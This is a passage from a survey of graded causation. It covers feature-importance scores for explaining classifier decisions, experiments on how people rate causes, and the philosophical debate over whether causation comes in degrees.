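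Létoffé and colleagues find cases where two of the simpler scores fail. Suppose feature 1 guarantees a decision by itself and the only other minimal sufficient reasons are {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. The Holler–Packel index ranks feature 2 above feature 1 because feature 2 appears in two reasons, while the Shapley score on the sufficiency game gives feature 1 a share of 17/21. The Responsibility index fails in the opposite way. It uses only the smallest reason containing each feature, so it ranks a feature in one reason of size two above a feature in ten reasons of size three.

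The Responsibility index is named after Chockler and Halpern's score, but it can reverse that score's results. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) stays closer to the original by using 1/size for the smallest minimal *contrastive* reason, whose size is the number of changes. The table compares Alice, whose two traits are each enough for a refusal, with Dan, whose customer status and record guarantee a refusal only together.

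| Score | Each of Alice's traits | Dan's status and record, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley or Banzhaf, sufficiency game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bertossi's contrastive version | 1/2 | 1 |

Alice's traits score higher under the Responsibility index because each could have produced the refusal alone. Dan's traits score higher under Bertossi's version because changing either would have reversed the refusal. The first two rows don't distinguish the cases.

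Biradar and colleagues prove that no score built from the list of reasons can meet four conditions at once: features in no reason score 0, the order in which features are listed doesn't matter, the scores sum to 1, and a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it and never falls when the feature appears in an additional reason. If {income} is the only reason for one decision and {credit} is the only reason for another, income must score 1 in the first and credit must score 1 in the second. If a third decision has both reasons, each feature must still score 1, so the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. Shapley scores on the sufficiency game avoid this contradiction because they don't meet the last condition. Income's score drops to 1/2 when {credit} becomes a second reason.

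Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices on a classifier designed to hide its bias from SHAP. The classifier predicted a criminal defendant's risk score from race alone when the record looked realistic, but used two unrelated features for the unrealistic records that SHAP generates as it samples. SHAP ranked race first in 42% of cases, while each of the three indices did so in at least 86%. The Responsibility index ranked race first most often, in 95% of cases, but it also ranked each of the two unrelated features first, often in a tie, in about 61%.

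All of these indices treat a set of features that almost guarantees a decision the same as one that does nothing to secure it. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) address this in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* by counting the inputs that would reverse the decision. Each minimal contrastive reason gets a weight equal to the number of ways to reverse the decision by changing all of its features, and its features share that weight equally. In their example, the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have weights of 1, 4 and 2. Each feature belongs to two reasons of the same size, so the three features would tie if every reason counted equally. With the weights, and averaging over the three reasons, features 1, 2 and 3 score 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 ranks first.

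### Long lists and slow checks

The number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty criteria, an applicant who meets all twenty has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each choice of ten. That is too many to read, and choosing any single one would be arbitrary.

Finding one reason takes fewer steps. We start with every feature fixed and try releasing them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it would make the remaining set insufficient. For Carla, releasing customer status first leads to {record, salary}, and releasing salary first leads to {customer, record}. The explanation she receives therefore depends on the order in which the program tries the features.

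Each step requires checking that no possible input with the fixed values gets a different decision. This is easy for a decision tree but can be very hard for a neural network or a large collection of trees, so programs use general-purpose logic solvers for those. Because the check covers all inputs, including unrealistic ones, it can also produce odd reasons. If a model gave unusual decisions only for people who had worked more years than they had lived, age and years of work would have to appear in the reasons for many ordinary decisions. Bertossi's method lets the user add rules that exclude such combinations.

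Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder still. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which exact SHAP scores are quick to calculate but deciding relevance is NP-complete. A score that is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features would decide relevance, so no such score can be quick to calculate for these circuits unless P = NP. This includes the score obtained by replacing SHAP's game with the sufficiency game.

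Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that running times varied widely between models. Computing their weighted scores took less than a hundredth of a second on average for decision trees. For boosted trees, which combine many small trees, it took less than a second on two datasets but 493 seconds on a third. On that third dataset, the Deegan–Packel index took 433 seconds and SHAP took a thousandth of a second. All the models used tabular data, and Huang and colleagues estimated the weights for their weighted scores from samples instead of counting exactly.

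Marques-Silva and colleagues think exact logical checks are unlikely to scale to large models, because estimating Shapley scores requires very many of them. They therefore check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which takes time proportional to the number of features multiplied by the sample size. This allowed them to compute scores for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, although they tested only twenty images. Their rankings were essentially uncorrelated with SHAP's, even when both methods used the same samples.

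Sampling makes the method faster but weakens the guarantee that made minimal reasons attractive. If every approved applicant in a sample happened to have a low salary, Dan's high salary would appear to guarantee his refusal. The method would then count his salary as relevant, although it is irrelevant under the bank's actual rule.

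## How people grade causes and the scores that model them

People arguing about these scores often appeal to intuition, such as the sense that a voter in an 11–0 landslide is less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 race. Psychologists study such intuitions by describing an event to many people, asking them to rate how much an input caused it, and comparing the ratings with the scores the formulas give.

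### Rare causes and likely causes

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a game from earlier experiments. Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin, and wins only if the dice total more than 11 and the coin comes up heads. Alex rolls a 12, gets heads and wins. In another version, the dice only have to total more than 2, which they almost always do. Alex needs heads in both versions, and it is equally likely in each. Yet participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin flip when the roll Alex needed was unlikely. Psychologists call this effect "supersession".

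People give a rare event a higher rating as a cause, an effect called "abnormal inflation". A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a lit match, but people say the match caused it, partly because oxygen is always present.

When either of two events would have been enough for an outcome, people rate the less likely event as less of a cause, the reverse of what they do when both events were needed. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a professor who applies to two committees for a computer and gets approval from both. If the professor needed both approvals, people rate a committee as more of a cause when it almost never approves anything. If one approval would have been enough, they rate such a committee as less of a cause. This second effect is called "abnormal deflation". Icard and colleagues derived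 it from their formula before they tested it, and two experiments confirmed it.

People's causal judgments depend on how normal an event is, which is a matter of rules as well as frequencies. In one scenario, an assistant and a professor take the last two pens from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist has none left to write a message with. If only assistants are allowed to take pens, people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if professors are allowed to take them too, even though both groups usually take pens in either version. In another experiment, the rule outweighed the frequencies. Participants still tended to pick out the professor when assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and professors were not allowed to but always did.

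One explanation is that people who act unusually can better foresee the result. If a colleague always does the same thing, someone who departs from their own routine can predict the combined result. Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado reported in 2021 that people rated an unusual and a usual agent as equally causal when the unusual one had no such advantage. This may well explain part of the effect for human agents, but it cannot explain the ratings in Alex's game, because dice and coins cannot foresee anything.

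### Scores based on normality

Halpern's remedy for the bodyguard and the antidote was to discount imagined situations that are much less normal than the real one. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock turned this idea into a ranking of causes. For each candidate, we look for situations in which the outcome is absent because the candidate is absent, perhaps with some other facts changed as well. The most normal of these is the candidate's best witnessing world. The candidate counts as a cause only if this world is at least as normal as what actually happened, and

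C₁ is more of a cause than C₂ if the best witnessing world of C₁ is more normal than that of C₂.

The ranking puts causes in order but doesn't assign them numbers. Icard and colleagues do assign numbers, using a theory of how people imagine alternatives. On this theory, people are more likely to imagine an event happening the more normal it is, and what they check depends on what they imagine. If they imagine that C did not happen, they check whether the outcome would have disappeared with everything else as it was. If they imagine that C did happen, they check whether the outcome would follow while the other events vary. In the simplified form that Morris and colleagues use,

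score of C = P(not C) × N + P(C) × S

N is 1 if C passes the but-for test and 0 otherwise. S is the probability of the outcome when C is present and the other events occur with their usual probabilities. People rarely imagine the absence of something as common as oxygen, so its necessity carries little weight.

Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas proposed a third score in 2024. People imagine many alternatives to what happened, and the score of C is the correlation between C and the outcome E across those alternatives. If the possible causes are independent of one another,

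score of C = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] × √[P(C)P(not C) / (P(E)P(not E))]

The first bracket is the difference that Sprenger defends. The square root adjusts it for how much C varies relative to the outcome. Quillien and Lucas assume that the imagined alternatives stay fairly close to what happened. The calculations below drop this assumption and use the events' ordinary probabilities, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of the two causes.

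Illari and colleagues give a simpler version of the game, in which a player rolls a six on one die (probability 1/6), tosses heads (probability 1/2) and wins a prize.

Suppose the prize requires both heads and a six. The best witnessing world for the six is heads without a six, with probability 5/12. For heads, it is a six with tails, with probability 1/12. The six therefore ranks first. It also ranks first on Icard and colleagues' measure, where the six scores 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 11/12 and heads scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12.

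If either a six or heads is enough to win, the player loses only when the die doesn't land on six and the coin lands tails. That situation is the best witnessing world for both causes, so they tie in Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking. Neither cause passes the but-for test, so N is 0 for both. Each guarantees the prize, so S is 1 for both, and each cause's score equals its own probability.

| Score | Six, prize requires both | Heads, prize requires both | Six, either is enough | Heads, either is enough |
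|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | first | second | tied | tied |
| Icard and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Quillien and Lucas | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

People rate the six higher when the prize requires both and heads higher when either is enough. Degree of responsibility doesn't depend on probabilities, so it can't reproduce either result, and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking reproduces only the first. The other three scores get both orders right. The difference does so for an odd reason, because its score for the six depends only on the chance of heads and would be the same if sixes were common. A single game can't distinguish these three scores, so an experiment meant to do so has to vary the two probabilities independently.

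### A hundred versions of one game

In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking, and wins a dollar only if the left one is green and the right one is blue. He draws green and blue and wins. The proportions of green balls in the left box and blue balls in the right box each ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, making a hundred versions. The 999 participants each saw up to five versions, chosen at random, and rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. A second experiment, with 1,013 other participants, was the same except that either colour was enough to win. Each version received about fifty ratings.

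Morris and colleagues then correlated each formula's predictions with the average ratings of the hundred versions. When Joe needed both balls, Icard and colleagues' measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation between versions. The rise above the base rate, one of the measures Sprenger rejects, did equally well. Both did better than a numerical version of Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking, and Icard and colleagues' measure also did better than the difference and causal power, which are identical in this game.

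When either ball was enough, Icard and colleagues' measure had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, much higher than any rival measure. The rise above the base rate now predicted the wrong trend, since it falls as green balls become more common, while people's ratings rose. Causal power was 1 in every version, so it predicted no differences in the ratings.

The largest errors concerned events that were certain. When Joe needed both balls and the left box held only green ones, the green ball's average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.27, while the trend across the other versions predicted at least 0.41. When the right box held only blue balls, the green ball's rating was 0.70, while the trend predicted at most 0.55. Once green was certain, the chance of blue made no detectable difference to the green ball's rating. Icard and colleagues' measure predicts a large difference,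 because it equals the chance of blue in that case.

Quillien and Lucas's later score fits these results better. If the left box holds only green balls, P(not C) is 0 and the green ball scores 0 whatever the chance of blue. If the right box holds only blue balls, Joe wins exactly when he draws green, so the green ball scores 1 unless green is certain too. Their formula also reproduces the slight fall in the green ball's rating as blue became more common when either ball was enough to win. This effect surprised Morris and colleagues. Earlier studies had not found it, and Icard and colleagues' measure does not predict it. The formula fails when blue is both certain and enough to win, because Joe then wins every time and there is no correlation to calculate. Participants still gave the green ball an average rating of 0.64 in that case.

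### Decisive players and critical players

Team games can test degree of responsibility more directly, because an experimenter can vary how many teammates' results would have to change before a player's own result decided the outcome. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two such studies and adds a third.

In the earliest study, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure under time pressure. Under one rule the team won if anyone got the exact answer, and under another it won only if everyone was within two of it. Participants then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. When several players had each done enough to win or lose the game, a player's rating was lower the more changes were needed to make that player decisive, as Chockler and Halpern's score predicts. But participants also blamed a player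 more for missing by four than for missing by three, although both errors were over the limit and so had the same effect on the result. The score is the same for both errors unless the modeller counts each point of error as a separate change.

A simpler possible explanation for the falling ratings is that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility equally among everyone who contributed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado designed a game in 2012 to rule this out. Each player has to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. The team wins only if players C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too.

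Suppose the team loses and only C succeeded. A would become decisive if D also succeeded, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If only B succeeded, A would become decisive if C and D succeeded and B failed, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/4. Equal division gives A the same blame in both cases, because three players failed in each, but participants blamed A less when B succeeded. In a second game, B and C swapped roles, so that A needed B's help and C could succeed in place of A and B. The effect on A's blame reversed. This is good evidence against equal shares, but not against every way of dividing responsibility, since the Shapley value for the loss also gives A less when only B succeeds (0) than when only C does (1/6).

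Another result conflicted with the score. When all four players failed in the first game, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although every player was two changes away from being decisive. Zultan and colleagues pointed out that only one pair of changes, success by C and D, makes A decisive. Two pairs make C decisive, because D has to succeed along with either A or B. They revised the score to count the sets of changes that would make a player decisive, as well as the number of changes in each set.

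Lagnado and colleagues then proposed a more general explanation, in which people also consider how important a player seemed before anyone played. The researchers call this the player's "criticality". A player whose success the team can't do without has a criticality of 1, and one of n interchangeable players has a criticality of 1/n. The values from this simple rule had a correlation of 0.97 with forty online participants' ratings of how critical player A was in various games.

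The same participants then saw the results of the games and rated A's responsibility from 0 to 100. Some sets of results varied A's criticality while keeping the degree of responsibility constant. In one such set, the team lost each time:

| Criticality of A | Degree of responsibility of A | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

Another set kept A's criticality at 1. The mean rating was 48 when A's degree of responsibility was 1/3, 58 when it was 1/2, and 82 and 90 in two situations where A was decisive. Both quantities therefore affected the ratings, and a change in the situation can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each member is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed four successes, each has a degree of 1/4. Participants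 nevertheless held A more responsible in the second case, where A's role had been more critical.

Degree of responsibility by itself had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. Lagnado and colleagues combined it with criticality in a weighted sum,

rating = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × degree of responsibility

where a is a constant and w is a weight between 0 and 1. This raised the correlation to 0.90. Illari and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that Chockler and Halpern's model closely predicts people's ratings, but the close fit depends on adding criticality.

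The overall fit is also weak evidence that modeling people's judgments requires a graded score. Replacing degree of responsibility with a but-for test, which gives 1 to decisive players and 0 to everyone else, lowered the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89, so the two were almost interchangeable in the situations that Lagnado and colleagues chose. The better evidence is that participants gave substantial ratings to players who were not decisive, and higher ratings to those who were closer to being decisive.

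### Weak causes and unsure judges

These comparisons mostly use averages, which can hide what individuals think. In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, about 70% of the average ratings lay between 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, but only 20% of the individual ratings did. So a middling average often came from averaging together the ratings of people who agreed that the green ball caused the win and people who did not.

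In *Are causal judgments graded?*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues reanalysed the ratings from four studies, including those of Icard and colleagues and Morris and colleagues. The ratings fell into three clusters, for "not a cause", "a cause" and something in between. The clusters remained when the probabilities changed. As a cause became rarer, the average rose because more people gave ratings in a higher cluster, not because everyone raised their rating slightly. O'Neill and colleagues also found that rounding each rating to one of three values preserved between 92% and 95% of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ratings spread evenly across the scale would still keep roughly 85% to 90%.

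The middle cluster could still reflect either weak causation or doubt, because Morris and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the green ball caused the win. They chose this wording partly to avoid suggesting that causes have degrees.

*Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* tested both possibilities. Its reanalysis of four earlier studies found that most ratings were categorical, with some gradation. In the first of its two experiments, participants tended to give graded ratings when they were unsure and ratings closer to "yes" or "no" when they were confident.

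The second experiment, about the businesses dumping waste, tested whether uncertainty could explain all of the gradation. As Illari and colleagues describe it, the experiment varied the number of businesses and whether waste from one of them was enough to cause contamination. Participants rated each business as less of a cause when there were more businesses, but they were no less confident in their ratings. Confidence accounted for some of the variation, but the number of causes, how normal they were and whether one was enough all had effects that confidence did not account for. Some participants were unsure whether something was a cause but thought that it must have been a major one if it was.

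Middling ratings in this study tended to come with low confidence, so Baron and colleagues conclude that such experiments give no reason to think that people intuitively regard causation as graded. They add that participants try to give sensible answers to whatever question an experimenter asks, and may use a scale to report how confident they are that something was a cause. Illari and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They reply that people can distinguish a cause's strength from their own confidence, and that people's ratings follow the same patterns on many scales.

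The data support Illari and colleagues' view that a middling rating can mean a weak cause. Baron and colleagues' argument relies on the link between middling ratings and low confidence, which the first experiment established. But low confidence is only part of the explanation, because ratings in the second experiment changed while confidence stayed the same. Participants in the ball game also had little to be unsure about, since they knew the rules, the contents of both boxes and which balls Joe drew.

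The link is weaker evidence for doubt than Baron and colleagues suppose, because it could arise even if people do judge strength. People might judge a cause by imagining a few alternatives and checking whether it matters in each. A strong cause would matter in nearly all of them and an irrelevant event in almost none, so the answer would be clear. A cause of middling strength would matter in only some, which would leave the person less certain after a few tries. In a sample of 3,020 people, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* that how normal a cause is affects confidence as well as ratings, as a model of this kind predicted. This support is limited because, according to O'Neill's *Causal Judgment*, many versions of the model failed to predict confidence and only one predicted both ratings and confidence.

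Illari and colleagues nevertheless go too far in calling degrees a fundamental part of how people think about causes. Most ratings are close to "yes" or "no", and some of the rest express doubt rather than a degree of causation. Consistent patterns across scales aren't conclusive either, because an average can rise smoothly even if each person answers yes or no. Averages are therefore evidence that people grade causes only if the experiment also reports the spread of individual ratings and asks about confidence separately. Ratings alone can't show whether causation itself has degrees.

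### Causal information and decisions

A graded explanation might be useful even to people who mostly think in yes-or-no terms, if it helps them decide what to do. In 2023, Samantha Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh tested how much causal information people need to make a decision. Illari and colleagues report that participants made choices in sixteen domains, and that those told only what the decision required, namely which cause was most likely to produce a given outcome, chose better than those given a complex causal model. Participants did no better with the most complex models than with no information.

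In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg, Eren Alay and Marsh, people trusted a causal model more when it omitted weak causes and less when it omitted strong ones. Illari and colleagues conclude from the two studies that degrees of causation can help to decide which causes to mention.

This is a good argument for ranking causes before explaining an outcome, but it doesn't show that people benefit from seeing the scores. The most useful information in Kleinberg and Marsh's study was the name of one cause, and a longer list with a number beside each entry might overwhelm people just as the complex models did. That cause was also the one most likely to produce an outcome in the future, which is closer to a probability of sufficiency than to responsibility for a past outcome. A person with diabetes deciding what to eat before exercise needs to know the likely cause of a future outcome, which may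 not be the cause most responsible for yesterday's low blood glucose.

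## The dispute over whether causation has degrees

Philosophers dispute whether one cause of an event can really be more of a cause than another, which is a separate question from whether people grade causes and find it useful to do so. Philosophers who think causation has degrees have to explain what the degrees measure, and those who deny it have to explain why doctors, historians and courts so often talk as though it did. The dispute is mostly about token causation. Baron and colleagues deny that token causation has degrees, but find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a whole population.

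### The case for degrees

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, starts from how people talk about causes in everyday and professional life. A historian may rank nationalism above militarism as a cause of the First World War, and a high school student may believe that her maths teacher did more than any of her other teachers to help her graduate with honours. These judgements affect what people do, such as whom the student keeps in touch with after she graduates. Demirtas argues that such judgements are hard to make sense of if causation has no degrees. Stephen Mumford, another supporter, hopes that every future theory of causation will accommodate "the scalarity of causes". Robert Northcott has proposed measuring a cause's strength by how much difference it makes, and he uses the same measure to grade explanations.

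Supporters use "degrees" in different senses. Demirtas defends a relative sense, which compares the causes of an outcome with each other. Northcott also defends an absolute sense, which measures one cause's impact in its own right. Neither sense implies that an effect, such as today's rain, can be more or less caused.

One objection is that something either is a cause or is not. Demirtas replies that a belief either is or is not justified, yet one belief can be more justified than another. Demirtas also argues that the main theories of causation leave room for degrees:

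- *Transfer theories* say that a cause passes energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect. If three people carry a heavy table and the strongest holds one side alone, that person transfers more energy than either of the others.
- *Counterfactual theories* say that an effect depends on its cause. If Suzy picks 600 of the 1,000 apples an orchard needs and Billy picks 400, more of the harvest depends on Suzy.
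- *Probabilistic theories* say that a cause raises the chance of its effect. A rainstorm raises the chance of a car accident more than slightly outdated glasses do.

The apple example is weak evidence that causation has degrees, because it is enough to say that Suzy picked more apples. The accident is a better example, because nobody can divide it into a part due to the rain and a part due to the glasses.

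Some theories of causation directly imply degrees. In 2000, David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if changes in when and how the first happens would change when and how the second happens, or if a chain of such influence connects them. On this theory, an event with more influence is more of a cause. Goh argues in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation* (2020) that the theory gives the wrong degrees in one case. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie's ball is set to ricochet twice before hitting it. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. If she had fired a moment earlier or later, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar just as it actually broke. Her shot therefore has very little influence,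 so on Lewis's theory it is much less of a cause than Bruno's.

Goh thinks that Sylvie's shot was at least as much a cause as Bruno's, and that we should hold this judgement as firmly as the judgement that her shot was a cause at all. But someone who denies that causation has degrees can also explain why Sylvie's shot was at least as much a cause, because on their view, if both shots were causes, neither was more of a cause than the other.

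### Causing something together

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, takes the middle position that causing has no degrees but contributing to a causing does. If Alice and Bob surround a tree by joining hands around it, neither surrounds it alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to the surrounding. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can together cause a crash that neither caused alone, and the drunkenness may have contributed more.

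On this view, the causes in a group together guarantee the effect, given the background facts, and no smaller part of the group does. A cause contributes more the closer it comes to guaranteeing the effect by itself:

contribution of C = P(E | C) / (sum of P(E | cause) over all the causes in the group)

Kaiserman applies the formula to a committee that votes unanimously against replacing old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so three votes make a majority. The chair and any one other member would have been enough, and so would the three others without the chair, so four overlapping groups each caused the injury. If every member had an even chance of voting this way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given any other member's. In a group made up of the chair and one other member,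 the chair therefore contributes 0.875/1.5, or about 0.58, and the other member about 0.42. In the group without the chair, each member contributes 1/3.

The formula captures the intuition that the chair's vote mattered more. Chockler and Halpern's count does not, because every vote here is one change away from being decisive and scores 1/2. But the formula gives each ordinary member two figures, 0.42 and 1/3, for two different causings of the same injury, and no overall figure for the injury. The figures also depend on which other causes we consider. The drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to the crash if the rainstorm is the only other cause we consider, but much less if we also count the design of the tyres and the slope of the road.

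Demirtas treats Kaiserman's degrees of causal contribution as essentially the same as degrees of causation in the relative sense, so the two disagree mainly about words. Kaiserman's evidence that causing has no degrees is partly grammatical: "the drunkenness caused the crash a lot" sounds wrong, while "contributed a lot to causing the crash" sounds fine. This is better evidence about English verbs than about causation itself. Baron and colleagues reject both views, although Helen Beebee, one of those colleagues, defended degrees of causal contribution in a 2020 article with Kaiserman.

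### The conflict between necessity and sufficiency

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that degrees of causation are an illusion. Sartorio is responding to a view in the ethics of war on which people are liable to more defensive harm the more they contribute to an unjust threat. Some philosophers use this view to explain why armies may not attack civilians, who usually contribute little. The argument runs as follows:

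1. If causal contributions had degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, including how close a cause comes to being necessary for the effect and how close it comes to being sufficient.
2. These criteria sometimes give conflicting answers.
3. No principle can settle the conflicts, which is unacceptable if there are real degrees to measure.
4. Causal contributions therefore have no degrees.

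The conflict appears when we compare three shootings.

| Case | Was your bullet enough to kill the victim? | Did the death depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| You are the only shooter | yes | yes |
| A bird slows your bullet and dislodges a boulder, and the bullet and boulder kill the victim together | no | yes |
| Many people shoot at once, and every bullet would have been fatal alone | yes | no |

You seem to contribute less when the bird intervenes than when you shoot alone, because your bullet is no longer enough. You also seem to contribute less when you are one of many shooters, because the victim would have died anyway. But ranking contributions by closeness to necessity puts yours higher in the bird case than in the case with many shooters, while ranking them by closeness to sufficiency reverses the order. Sartorio reports no clear intuition about which ranking is right.

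Illari and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with two assassins who fire at the same moment. In one version, it takes both bullets to kill the victim. In the other, either bullet is enough. Chockler and Halpern's score and the Responsibility index conflict in the same way. Chockler and Halpern's score for each bullet is higher when both were needed, while the Responsibility index is higher when either was enough.

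Causes of the same outcome can also produce the conflict. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio gives the example of a bean dish. The black beans are a main ingredient, but any other beans could have replaced them. The dish has only a little cilantro, but no other herb would have worked in its place. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more, all things considered.

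Sartorio offers alternative accounts of the individual cases to explain why people still see degrees. *Does causation come in degrees?* (Chen, 2025) reports one of them, that no cause is ever enough by itself. A cause is enough only given a suitable background, and your slowed bullet was enough given the falling boulder. This explains away the impression that the bird reduced your contribution. But it also weakens closeness to sufficiency as a criterion, and a supporter of degrees could respond by using only closeness to necessity. They would then have to accept that someone who fires one of many fatal bullets contributes very little to the death.

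### Replies to the conflict

Demirtas replies that conflicting accounts of something do not show that it is an illusion. Utilitarianism and Kant's categorical imperative conflict over which acts are right, but few people conclude that nothing is right. Theories of causation also conflict over yes-or-no cases. In overdetermination, none of the sufficient inputs is a cause under a simple counterfactual theory, while all of them may be causes under a transfer theory. Yet nobody infers from this that causation is an illusion.

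This shows that conflict alone is not enough to establish Sartorio's conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, however, because utilitarians and Kantians each give reasons for thinking the other side's theory is wrong, whereas Sartorio claims that each criterion gets something right and that there is no reason to prefer either. Demirtas doesn't offer such a reason, but says it is too early to give up because philosophers have paid little attention to degrees of causation.

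Another response is to combine the criteria. Icard and colleagues' measure already does this by giving necessity more weight the rarer the cause is. But their formula was designed to predict people's judgements, so its success at that doesn't show that its weights are correct for causation itself. Demirtas also concedes that Sartorio could construct new conflicts using criteria other than these two.

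A supporter can instead accept that some contributions are incomparable. According to Illari and colleagues, Joshua Goh defended this "incommensurable" approach in a 2023 reply to Sartorio. On this approach, you contribute more as the only shooter than you do with the bird or among many shooters, but there may be no answer to which of those last two contributions is greater. This position is coherent, since comparisons of health can work the same way. Someone can be clearly healthier than one friend and neither healthier nor less healthy than another, whose heart is stronger but whose lungs are weaker.

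Chen adapts an example of Sartorio's in which a soldier shoots civilians whom other soldiers would have shot anyway, while a civilian engineer repairs an electronic warfare system that nobody else could repair. The soldier's act is sufficient but not necessary for the deaths, and the engineer's is necessary but not sufficient. If the sizes of their contributions cannot be compared, they cannot explain why the soldier is the more legitimate target. This is a serious problem for using degrees of causation to justify protecting civilians, but not for the claim that causation has degrees.

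Chen adds that supporters should not declare contributions incomparable just to escape a conflict, and proposes the general condition that two contributions are comparable only if the dimensions on which they differ have a common measure. Chen defends incomparability on this basis, and also considers choosing better criteria or giving up the link between causal contribution and moral responsibility.

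### Cutting out the middleman

Baron and colleagues dispute what they call the Practice Argument for degrees of causation. Its first claim is that some practice, such as blaming one person more than another, is reasonable. Its second is that the practice would be reasonable only if causation came in degrees. They accept the first claim and reject the second. If two cars collide and one driver was texting while the other was watching the road, the texting driver deserves more blame. The difference in their care explains this without any difference in how much each caused the crash.

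When an outcome has parts, as the lake's pollution does, Baron and colleagues ask who caused more of it instead of who was more of a cause of it. The same approach applies to Demirtas's apples.

Sometimes the person who caused more of the harm does not seem more responsible for it. Baron and colleagues return to the two directors of a bankrupt company, one whose decisions lost it a million dollars and one whose decisions lost it a hundred thousand. Suppose the first was only mildly negligent, as many directors are, while the second took out unauthorised loans and failed to make basic checks. If we care about negligence, the second director is more responsible for the bankruptcy. But this is hardly because the second was more of a cause, and we can simply say that the second was more negligent.

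Baron and colleagues' next example has an indivisible outcome. Three bullies, X, Y and Z, torment a victim. Y and Z join in only if X goads them, and Z needs goading from at least one of the other two. Baron and colleagues suppose that X is the most culpable and Z the least. Someone who thinks causation has degrees could say that X was the most necessary for the bullying, so X was its greatest cause and therefore the most culpable. Baron and colleagues instead explain X's greater culpability directly by X being the most necessary, without claiming that X was the greatest cause.

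They call this strategy "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who says that X was more of a cause than Y must be able to say why, perhaps because X raised the probability of the outcome more, acted closer to it in time or transferred more energy. Whatever the reason, it can justify blaming X more without mentioning degrees of causation. The strategy also applies to science, where probabilities can directly measure how much a factor explains.

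One could use this reasoning against almost anything that has a definition. For example, if causation is a kind of counterfactual dependence, we could talk about dependence instead of causation. Baron and colleagues recognise this, and claim only that the reasoning makes degrees of causation dispensable.

Demirtas had already argued that even if each case has other explanations, degrees of causation are preferable because they explain all the cases with a single principle. This would be a good argument if the degrees were the same quantity in every case, but Demirtas's own examples use energy for the table, a portion of the outcome for the apples and probability for the rainstorm. If "more of a cause" means something different in each case, then degrees of causation explain the cases with several principles that share a name.

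### The co-authors

Baron and colleagues argue that we not only can but should do without degrees of causation. In support, they consider how three authors might write a paper like theirs. Author A supplies the main idea, without which there might have been no paper, but does almost no other work. Author B puts in most of the hours, on tasks that others could have done, such as compiling the bibliography. Author C writes most of the words.

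A's contribution was the most necessary, B's was perhaps the closest to sufficient, and C contributed the most words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose. The others may owe A the most gratitude for the idea, but may also think A should do the rewriting after doing so little of the work. Baron and colleagues argue that nothing makes one of these features the true degree of causation. If someone asks who contributed more, we should ask "more what?", and answering "more causing" doesn't help. Singling out one feature would also wrongly suggest that it matters more than the others for every purpose.

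The bullying example has the same problem once we add more detail. X is the ringleader, but suppose Z does most of the bullying while Y watches for teachers. Anyone deciding whom to punish most has to weigh these roles, and calling one of them the greatest causal contribution doesn't help them do that.

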